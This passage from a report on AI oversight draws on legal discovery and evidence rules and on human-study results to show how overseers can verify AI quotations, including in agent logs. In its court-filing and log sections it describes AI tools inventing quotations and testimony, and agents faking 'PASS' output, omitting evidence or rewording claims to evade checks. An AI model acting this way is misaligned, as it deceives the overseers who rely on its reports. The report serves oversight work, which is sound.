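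A lawyer must then sign the response. Under Civil Rule 26(g), as printed in William & Mary's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a "reasonable inquiry". For disclosures that parties must make without a request, it also certifies that they are "complete and correct". McConnell (2019) argues on the Drug and Device Law blog that this second certification doesn't cover responses to requests, and the rule's wording supports that reading. In *Discovery Disputes*, Gómez-Arostegui's (2025) list of what a lawyer certifies for responses includes sound legal positions, a proper purpose and proportionate effort, but not completeness. The signature therefore assures the buyer that someone made a reasonable search, but not that the response includes every heat test.

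If a lawyer breaks the certification rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction, which may include paying the other side's costs. Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* notes that courts have used this power sparingly in disputes over electronic documents. Courts can also respond to missing evidence by changing how they weigh the remaining evidence. In 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that senior officers of World Wrestling Entertainment were responsible for the loss of evidence, mostly Signal messages. According to *Delaware Chancery Court Imposes Sanctions For Spoliation Of Signal Messages* (Mealey's, 2026), the court presumed a narrow set of facts and raised the standard of proof. This resembles the economists' advice to treat silence as bad news, except that the court first established that the evidence had existed.

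| Step | Failure it addresses | Who bears the cost | Equivalent duty on an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The party answers an easier question | The requester, who must work out what to ask for | Answer the overseer's question from all the sources the overseer names |
| Search | The party overlooks documents | The producing party | Record which files it searched and how, so that someone can repeat the search |
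| Production | The party supplies only excerpts | The producing party copies, and the requester reads | Supply each whole source with fixed page or sentence numbers |
| Privilege log | The party withholds documents without admitting it | The producing party writes the log, and the requester pays to challenge it | List every relevant passage it withheld, with the reason |
| Certification | The party answers carelessly or evasively | The lawyer who signs | State what it read and whether it found anything against its answer |
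| Sanctions | The party hides or destroys evidence | The offender | Lose the reward in training, or have the claim rejected, if a check finds an omission |

The producing party normally pays for the search. *Good Faith in Discovery*, a law-journal article, lists shifting costs to the requesting party among many reforms that rule makers have tried "without much positive effect". An AI system can search and copy with little effort, so most of the work would fall to the overseer, who has to read the result. If the system handed over 8,000 documents in answer to a question about one test, it would satisfy a duty to produce, but the overseer might never find the right page.

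### Estimating what a search missed

The buyer can't tell from a promise of reasonable inquiry how much the search missed. Reviewers can estimate this by reading a random sample of the documents the other side did not produce, which they call an elusion test.

Suppose the manufacturer has 100,000 documents and produces 8,000, of which 7,200 are relevant. Reviewers draw 1,500 at random from the other 92,000 and find 6 relevant ones. If the sample is typical:

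relevant documents missed = 6/1,500 × 92,000 = 368

recall = 7,200 / (7,200 + 368) = 95.1%

Recall here is the share of relevant documents that the manufacturer produced. The estimate is based on only six documents, so it could easily be wrong by several points. The table gives the 95% confidence interval.

| | Relevant share of the unproduced documents | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
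| Fewest missed | 0.147% | 135 | 98.2% |
| Estimate | 0.400% | 368 | 95.1% |
| Most missed | 0.869% | 799 | 90.0% |

A sample of 1,500 would contain six or fewer relevant documents only 2.5% of the time if the true share were 0.869%, and six or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.147%. Reviewers who read four times as many documents and found 24 relevant ones would get the same estimate, with an interval of about 93% to 97%. Even if a sample of 1,500 contained no relevant documents, there could still be up to about 184 missed ones, at 95% confidence.

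The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every relevant document in the sample. If they overlooked half, the sample contained 12 relevant documents, which implies 736 missed documents and a recall of about 91%. The manufacturer's staff have a reason to overlook some, so someone else should draw and judge the sample.

Recall can also be high when the most important documents are missing, because it counts every document equally. The reports of the two failed heat tests may be among the missing 5%. If the manufacturer deliberately held back ten damaging documents, a random sample of 1,500 would include at least one of them only about 15% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to read about 24,000 documents.

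An overseer can use the same method on an AI system by sampling passages that the system read but did not quote, then asking a person or a separate model whether each one bears on the question. Over many routine answers, this measures how often the system omits relevant passages. For a single important answer, having an opponent search for the most damaging omitted passage works better, because a random sample will probably miss it.

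### The right to hear the rest

Suppose the case reaches trial, and the buyer's lawyer tells the jury that the manufacturer's engineer wrote "I knew the pump had failed". The full sentence was "I knew the pump had failed, so I had it repaired and tested again". Under Evidence Rule 106, the completeness rule, the manufacturer can require the buyer's side to introduce the rest of the sentence. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Rule 106*, covers the rest of a statement, and separate statements too, if fairness requires the jury to hear them alongside the quoted part.

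The Legal Intelligencer's *Use Rule 106 to Your Advantage* explains that the opponent, here the manufacturer, may interrupt as soon as the misleading part comes in, whoever is questioning the witness. The jury therefore hears the context before a first impression settles. The rule also covers other statements, so the opponent can bring in a separate letter, or a page far from the quoted one, which a fixed window of surrounding text would miss.

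Until December 2023, a hearsay objection could defeat the rule. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, and courts generally exclude it. The buyer may use the engineer's words against the manufacturer, but when the manufacturer offers the rest of the same sentence in its own favour, the rest can count as hearsay. Courts disagreed about what to do. Some held that a party who misleads with one part forfeits the right to object to the remainder (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025). The amended rule admits the remainder despite a hearsay objection. It also now covers unrecorded speech and statements made through conduct or sign language (John Marshall Law School, 2023).

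The completeness rule addresses misleading excerpts, but it puts most of the burden on the opponent, who must know that the missing part exists and persuade the judge that fairness requires it. The rule doesn't entitle the opponent to read out the entire document. An AI system under a similar duty would have to display, next to its quotation, any passage that a second system or the overseer shows is necessary for a fair reading. In most AI debates, the missing passage appears only in the opponent's next turn, when the judge may already have formed a view.

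Civil Rule 32(a)(6), which The Legal Intelligencer also describes, applies to depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before trial. A party that offers only part of a deposition may have to introduce other parts that belong with it, and any party may introduce further parts itself. Under a similar rule, an AI system that quoted one answer from an interview would have to add the follow-up answer in which the witness took it back.

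### Originals and summaries

The Evidence Rules also deal with copies that differ from the source. Rule 1002, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)*, generally requires a party who wants to prove the content of a document, recording or photograph to produce the original. Rule 1003 allows a duplicate unless someone genuinely questions the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair. The party relying on the document must therefore keep it and bring it. Likewise, an AI system should quote from the saved source, never from its notes or an earlier summary. If it has only a scan or a translation, it should identify it as such and keep the original available.

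Rule 1006 allows a summary, chart or calculation in place of material too bulky to examine conveniently in court, such as 300 test reports. The current version took effect in December 2024. *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* requires the party offering the summary to let the other parties examine or copy the underlying documents at a reasonable time and place, and allows the court to order that party to bring the documents to court. The offering party pays to prepare the summary and provide access, and its opponent pays to check the summary.

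An AI system that counts the failures in 300 reports would have a similar duty to hand over all the reports along with its table of verdicts. If it handed over only a list of the failures, the overseer couldn't find any that the system had missed.

### When a changed quotation changes the meaning

A string search rejects every altered quotation, although many alterations are harmless. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which alterations matter in a libel case. The journalist Janet Malcolm had taped more than 40 hours of interviews with Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. She published long passages in quotation marks that made him look arrogant and foolish. The Court considered six of the disputed passages, none of which matched the tapes exactly.

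| Published quotation | What the tapes contain | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | He was "much too junior" for senior analysts to be seen with him | Yes |
| He would make Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless", and in another part of the interview, he planned great parties there | Yes, though the Court found this one closer |
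| He took a new middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his family's roots | No |
| He didn't know why he had put a rude remark about psychoanalysis in a paper | He put it in because "it was true" | Yes |
| He was, after Freud, "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | No other analyst shared his position | Yes |
| Told that silence was "the honorable thing", he replied that his superior "had the wrong man" | The same reply, but to a longer plea that also offered to save face and hinted at getting his job back | Yes |

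Malcolm's last quotation leaves out words, so Masson misleadingly appears to refuse to be honourable, when on the tape he refuses what sounds partly like a bribe. A program that searched for "he had the wrong man" would still find those words in the transcript.

The Court held that a deliberate alteration of a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Masson had argued that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax made a quotation false. The majority thought this too strict, because reporters have to turn rambling speech into readable sentences and often work from notes. It also rejected the lower court's rule, which protected any "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said, as too lenient, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words and not the writer's reading of them.

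Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, disagreed on this point. White thought that a writer who puts words in quotation marks, knowing the speaker never said them, has told a knowing falsehood, whatever the words mean. A writer who is unsure of the words can leave out the quotation marks.

White's rule suits AI systems better. A system that copies from a saved text doesn't have to tidy up rambling speech and has no good reason to quote from memory, so an overseer loses little by requiring the exact words. The majority's test is more useful for deciding how serious a failed match is. An overseer might ask for a new copy of the passage if the system changed someone's stated reason for a middle name, but would have reason to recheck everything else from that system if it invented a boast.

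The decision concerned libel of a public figure and only sent the case back for trial. Middle Tennessee State University's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* reports that the jury in the second trial found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel required. A court can therefore find a quotation false without penalising anyone for it. An overseer deciding only whether to believe a claim doesn't need to prove recklessness.

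### Invented quotations in court filings

Lawyers who use AI to write briefs have given courts many quotations that no judge wrote. The best-known count is Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. By May 17, 2026, the database had 1,455.

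Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Most of the other decisions in the tracker involve people representing themselves. These figures include invented cases and misdescribed rulings as well as invented quotations, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed.

Opponents don't catch every error in a filing. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion where the lawyers had cited irrelevant law, misdescribed a ruling or quoted inaccurately. The judge held back an order to see what the other side would do. In its November 2025 response, the other side flagged one nonexistent quotation.

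In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) describes a January 2026 brief that contained invented quotations from real cases. When the opponents pointed this out, the lawyers filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, it still cited one case as authority for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, although that case was about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit.

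Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) adds that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

An AI system could make the same correction. A string search would have caught the first brief, but the second contained nothing to search for. If a system's quotation fails the check, the overseer should therefore reject the claim it supported until the system finds other evidence. Letting the system reword the claim as a paraphrase would reward it for making the error harder to detect.

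AI tools can also invent evidence, which can be worse than inventing law. In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a murder appeal brief that contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Reuters reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (The Jerusalem Post) that the lawyer had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The preference for originals guards against this risk, since the lawyer had the source but cited the summary instead.

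Tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Newer versions may do better, but lawyers still have to read the cited case.

Most of what courts now require of lawyers who use AI comes from an older duty. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Will held that lawyers can't hand this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with invented authority had broken the rule, so lawyers can't defend themselves by saying they signed without reading.

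Some courts have added specific requirements. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". In 2025, Vice Chancellor Will ordered a litigant who had cited nonexistent cases to attach a certificate to future filings. Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* (2025) reports that the certificate must include a sworn statement disclosing any use of generative AI. Disclosure helps a judge decide what to check more closely, but the duty to verify does more because it requires someone to compare the words with the source.

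Penalties vary widely. In August 2026, the federal judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) only warned a lawyer, partly because the lawyer appreciated how serious the error was. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Paying whoever finds the error is worth copying in AI oversight because it gives an opponent a reason to check every quotation.

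### Where the comparison with courts fails

Court rules depend on an opponent who wants to find omitted text and can afford to look for it. An overseer usually has no such opponent. A second AI system can fill this role, but it may miss the same things as the first, and it has an incentive to find omissions only if its developer has trained it to. The Pennsylvania case suggests that even a paid opponent with a strong motive may find only some of the errors.

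Penalties don't carry over well to AI systems either, because a system has no money, clients or right to practise that it could lose, as a lawyer does. Developers can lower its reward in training when they catch an omission, but this may teach it to avoid only the omissions they can detect. The law's other approach is to hold a person responsible. If an analyst has to sign an AI-written report and answer for its quotations, the penalty falls on someone who can respond to it. But the rising number of cases suggests that many people sign without checking, even when the penalties are public and the check takes minutes.

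Courts also have more time than an overseer does. A party gets 30 days to answer a request for documents, and discovery can last for months. An overseer may have to approve an answer within minutes, so they couldn't demand full production, a log and a sample for every claim.

Unlike the buyer in a lawsuit, who has to rely on the manufacturer to hand over its files, an overseer often already has the source and can search it without the system's help. The overseer can therefore reserve the full procedure for the most important answers and a random sample of the rest. If a full check always exposed a misleading excerpt, checking 2% of answers at random would have about an 87% chance of catching at least one of 100 misleading answers.

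## How people and model judges use quoted evidence

People who check an AI system's answers usually catch more mistakes when they read the source than when they read an AI-written explanation. Explanations are quicker to read and help when the answer is right, but people also tend to believe them when the answer is wrong.

### Source passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. Each of five groups got a different kind of help. Some participants read Wikipedia paragraphs, and ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same paragraphs.

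| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| One argument for each side | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. This near tie depends on ChatGPT having been right about 78% of the claims. If it had been right about half of them, the rates in the table imply that people would have been right 67% of the time with the paragraphs and 61% with the explanation. If it had been right about 95%, people would have done better with the explanation (84%) than with the paragraphs (78%), but ChatGPT alone would have been more accurate than people with either. An overseer improves accuracy only by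 catching ChatGPT's errors, and people were worse at catching them with the explanation than with no help.

Participants often said that an explanation convinced them because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Quotation can therefore make a bad argument more persuasive. People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated both facts as true. A more capable model would probably give people fewer clues of this kind.

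Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a similar test with 162 people and a newer model. Participants checked 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the model for plausible errors. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw an explanation from a model instructed to justify the answer.

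| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates are calculated from the two rows above them, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the explanation missed more than half of the errors. People with the three paragraphs were a little too suspicious, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked needed detail. When the answer was a list or a summary, people did best with the full article, although its advantage over the paragraphs may be due to chance.

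Participants did not say they trusted the explanations more than the article or the paragraphs. But those who read explanations rated their trust in the AI behind the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Asking people whether they trust an explanation is therefore a poor way to measure how it affects their judgement.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

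Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help people. Their assistant, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, checks one sentence at a time. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, copies out useful quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict.

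The assistant judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the human vote was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with the assistant's 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the assistant decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

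The researchers then gave ten groups, averaging 72 people each, different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how often individual raters in five of these groups were right about the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | Same as unaided | Same as unaided |
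| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (estimate) |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | Same as unaided | Same as unaided |

"Same as unaided" means that the researchers found no significant difference. The estimate of 45% follows from the other figures in its row.

Quotations helped people when the assistant's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, but misled people so often when it was wrong that most of the benefit disappeared. People also relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasoning. Search results alone made no difference, so the benefit probably came from the selection of relevant quotations.

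The two opposing outputs resembled a short debate. They neither misled nor helped participants. They contained twice as much text as any other version, and many participants may have ignored them.

The evidence against showing reasoning with verdicts is stronger than the evidence for showing quotations. The over-reliance had a p-value below 0.001, while the gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of assistance with none.

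Quotations also stopped making a detectable difference once the raters had more practice. In a later round, the raters got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right without help, and seeing the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues report that combining the assistant with people who saw quotations reached 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% for the original combination. Some of that rise is probably due to practice, because the same comparison in the later round gave 90.5% and 90.3%.

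### The follow-up on other tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried combining people and AI on a wider range of work. They recruited more than 420 people and collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including tests of expert knowledge, long texts and deception detection. On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

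People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions these were. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An overseer who reviews only the answers the AI is unsure about would therefore miss many of its errors.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but by 5.3 points where it was wrong, an increase that may be due to chance. The result confirms the problem with explanations, but these participants had no quotations to check, so it doesn't show whether quotations would solve that problem.

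### Whether people open the evidence

A quotation can't help an overseer who doesn't read it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier experiments clicked on links to sources. In their own study, they put the evidence one click away, in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for all eight claims. The task and instructions may explain part of the difference, but making evidence easy to open takes little effort and seems to get more people to open it.

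In this experiment, explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance. People accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, and 32% or 39% with one, depending on its type. Easy access to the evidence may have protected them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that discusses the experiment, reports that participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. But explanations did reduce how much people read, with 55% to 57% opening all the evidence, compared with 83% when there was no explanation.

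Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of reliability and treated passages with statistics as more credible. An AI system could exploit this by quoting passages full of numbers to get its answer accepted.

Checking a citation may also undo the trust that its presence creates. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Average trust was 7.55 when people checked random citations and 7.73 when answers had no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

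### From quotation to free synthesis

Quotations make an answer easier to check but often less useful. To measure this trade-off, Worledge and colleagues compared five kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | How it uses the sources | Average length | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Lists passages of about 1,000 characters | 236 words | – |
| Quoted | Joins exact quotations with a few words of its own | 57 words | 9.7% |
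| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations but keeps all their information | 60 words | 11.3% |
| Entailed | Can also leave things out and draw conclusions that follow from the quotations | 33 words | 14.8% |
| Abstractive | Can also add claims that the quotations don't support | 38 words | 23.8% |

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers and then rewrote each one in the three freer styles, so all four versions started from the same evidence. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with citations added afterwards, and Google Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. Thirty-one people rated the seven systems' answers to 480 questions. Some questions were ordinary web searches or medical questions, while others required combining several sources or explaining something to a child of about eight.

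As answers moved away from the source wording, people rated them up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to check each sentence. Rewording the quotations alone increased checking time by more than 40%. The ratings measure how useful an answer seemed, so a convincing false answer can get a high rating. People found Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, although citations fully supported only 15.0% of Gemini's sentences.

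Quoted answers lost marks for different reasons depending on the question. Medical answers were usually too long. Answers for children kept difficult words such as "bicameral". On questions that required several sources, the system often gave the evidence without the conclusion. Asked whether two films had directors from the same country, it quoted that one director was Argentine and the other British, but never said "no". An overseer could avoid this by asking the system to state its conclusion in its own words and then give the quotations.

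Faults in quoted answers were also easier to see. About 68% of the unsupported sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader notices at once. In entailed answers, 67% of the unsupported sentences had a citation that supported only part of the sentence, so the reader had to check the citation to find the unsupported part.

The researchers also counted citations that supported nothing in the sentence that cited them. They found 3 among 1,383 citations in quoted answers and 23 among 998 in entailed ones. In all three quoted cases, the system had taken the words out of context. One answer about property rights in India quoted a statement from an exam question that asked students which of several statements were correct, so the page did not present it as a fact.

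The rate of 3 in 1,383 does not measure how often quotations mislead, because a source will nearly always support at least part of a sentence that consists mainly of a quotation from it. The annotators also judged each sentence separately, so this measure would not detect contrary evidence that a system had left out.

### Checked facts that mislead a judge

Checking some of the facts in a debate can make a judge less accurate. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries, with one copy defending a wrong answer. The debaters had a page of facts about the countries, but the judge did not. The judge could ask another copy of the model, which had the page, whether a few of the debaters' statements were correct. Each question had three debates, for a total of 318. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

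| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% (39 debates) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the checking model wrongly rejected something the honest debater had said. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute. The checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which is a kind of mistake a string search can't make.

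In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater's whole case. A careless judge might make the same mistake with quotations, giving an AI system credit for quoting that the pump passed its pressure test, although this has no bearing on the failed heat tests.

The larger judge was right in 98.1% of debates before it checked anything, so it had little room to improve. The experiment also used small models and only one set of invented texts. It suggests that checking one or two statements in a long debate can lead a judge to give those statements too much weight, but it doesn't show that checking usually does harm.

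### Labelling what an excerpt describes

Judges can also reject good answers because they can't tell what the evidence is about. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, in which case the reviews included one that exposed the error. Half of the tests labeled each review with its restaurant's name, and the other half used the same reviews without the names.

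Labels reduced a model's odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about two-thirds across 4,551 judgements. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Next-80B. In the version with the longest account of the assistant's checks, it rejected 96% of correct recommendations without labels and 65% with them. About 60% of the reasons models gave for wrong rejections without labels were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. No model gave that reason when the reviews were labelled.

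The researchers also varied how much the assistant wrote about the checks it claimed to have done. The models caught at least 99% of errors at every length, but longer accounts made some of them reject more correct recommendations. Suppose a model checks 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. At the average rates without labels, it would miss about 7 errors and wrongly reject 195 correct recommendations if it saw no account. With a detailed account, it would miss none but wrongly reject 300. Showing the detailed account is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 15 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation.

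Two Claude models were much less sensitive to these accounts than the three open models. Because the decisive review was always visible, the experiment can't show whether a long account would help hide an error that is harder to find.

An exact quotation can leave out what it refers to. If a quotation from a pump report reads "It failed its heat test twice", an overseer comparing 300 reports can't tell which pump failed. The program that displays the quotation should show the names of the pump and the report next to it, and take both from the source instead of relying on the AI system to supply them.

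### What to show, in what order, and with what mark

An overseer looking for errors should first see the claim and a few labelled quotations, each shown in its full sentence. The screen should hide the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence until the overseer has made a first judgement. This design fits the earlier debate test in which a model judge did best with quotations alone. If the answer summarises a long document, the whole document should be one click away, since a few passages may not be enough to check the summary.

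None of these experiments directly compared showing quotations before and after an explanation. But Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it, and in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people opened less evidence when they were given explanations. Xu and colleagues found that when an AI made two suggestions, people tended to stick with the first and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. So when two systems quote evidence for opposing answers, the program should vary which side comes first.

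The effect of a "verified" mark is less certain, because none of these experiments tested one separately. Jain and colleagues told raters that quotations were guaranteed to come from the web page but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. The quotations still helped less experienced raters, so such a narrow guarantee doesn't seem to prevent people from benefiting from them.

The safest approach is probably to check every quotation and remove any that fail, so that a verification mark never makes one side's evidence look better than the other's. A short note beside each remaining quotation could then read "These words are in the test report". A green tick beside the answer would be a mistake, because readers could easily think someone had checked the answer itself.

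Developers could test this by giving two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, with the same exact quotations, and showing the mark to only one group. They should count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected separately, because overall accuracy could hide the mark's effect, as it did with explanations.

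## Quoting from the records of an AI system's own work

An overseer may want to check what an AI system did as well as what it read. Suppose an AI agent runs the pump tests itself by sending commands to a test rig, then writes the report. To check the report, someone has to compare it with the agent's log, which may contain thousands of entries. A developer can give this job to a second model and require it to cite the log lines that support each finding.

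Logs are harder to quote from than published documents. The agent wrote part of the log, so a quotation may only repeat the agent's own claim. Logs also contain many similar entries, so a program that checks quotations can match a number to the wrong entry.

### How review tools link findings to a transcript

Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing records of AI conversations and agent runs, numbers every message before a reviewer model reads the transcript. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, part of the tool's documentation, explains that the default prompt asks the reviewer a question and tells it to cite message numbers in its explanation. In one example, the reviewer finds that an assistant refused to help hack a neighbour's WiFi and cites M2, the message containing the refusal. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, code then converts "M2" into a reference to the stored message, so a person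 can open the original.

This works like LongCite's sentence numbers. But the explanation is free text, and the documentation describes no check that the cited message supports it. If the message is long, the overseer also has to find the relevant line. Scout has a separate scanner that searches for exact wording without using a model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of searching an assistant's messages for "password".

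Scout's settings also affect what the reviewer can cite. By default, Scout leaves out system messages, which usually contain the developer's instructions. A reviewer might therefore report that an agent deleted a file without permission, when the developer had told it to in the system message. Scout also splits very long transcripts and has the reviewer read each part separately, so an agent's claim may be in one part and the test result that contradicts it in another.

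Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, uses one model to question the model under test and another to judge the conversation. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge scores each kind of behaviour from 1 to 10 and justifies any score above 1 by citing message numbers. Safety Research's *Scorer* describes an earlier version in which the judge also copied out quotations. Neither version's documentation specifies whether software compares the citations with the transcript.

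Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, has a setting that makes the reviewer support its explanation with specific passages. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* adds that messages keep their original numbers when the reviewer reads only an excerpt, so its citations still point to the right messages. But Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that a reviewer summarising other reviewers' findings can cite only what it receives directly. If it receives only their summaries, its citations point to another model's words, and the overseer has to trace each claim back through the earlier steps.

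To test any of these tools, developers can change one word in a quotation, or cite a message that doesn't exist, and check whether the tool flags the error.

### Who wrote the line

An exact quotation from a log proves different things depending on who controlled the text.

| Line in the pump log | Who controls the text | What an exact quotation shows |
|---|---|---|
| "The heat test passed" | The agent | The agent said that the test passed |
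| A command to start the heat test | The agent | The agent asked for the test |
| "PASS", printed by a script | Whoever wrote the script, possibly the agent | The script printed "PASS" |
| "Result: pass", saved by the rig where the agent can't edit it | The rig | The rig recorded a pass |

Reviewers can easily trust tool output too much. An agent can write a script that prints "PASS" without testing anything, or save a false result to a file and read it back later. Docent stores tool output separately from the agent's messages and can record which command produced it. This helps a reviewer match a result to a command, but doesn't show whether the agent wrote the program that the command ran.

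According to Anthropic, the model that runs a test in Petri can simulate the result of a tool call. A quotation from a simulated result shows what the tested model saw. That is enough to support a finding about how the model reacted, but not to show that anything happened outside the conversation.

The assistant's messages may contain words the model didn't write, because a tester can write the start of a reply and let the model continue. In April 2026, Scout began to mark such text for reviewers and to distinguish a model's reasoning from a summary of it, according to release notes by Meridian Labs (2026). Without these marks, a reviewer could blame the model for the tester's words.

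To show that an agent misreported its work, a reviewer needs two quotations, one from the agent's statement and one from a record the agent couldn't change.

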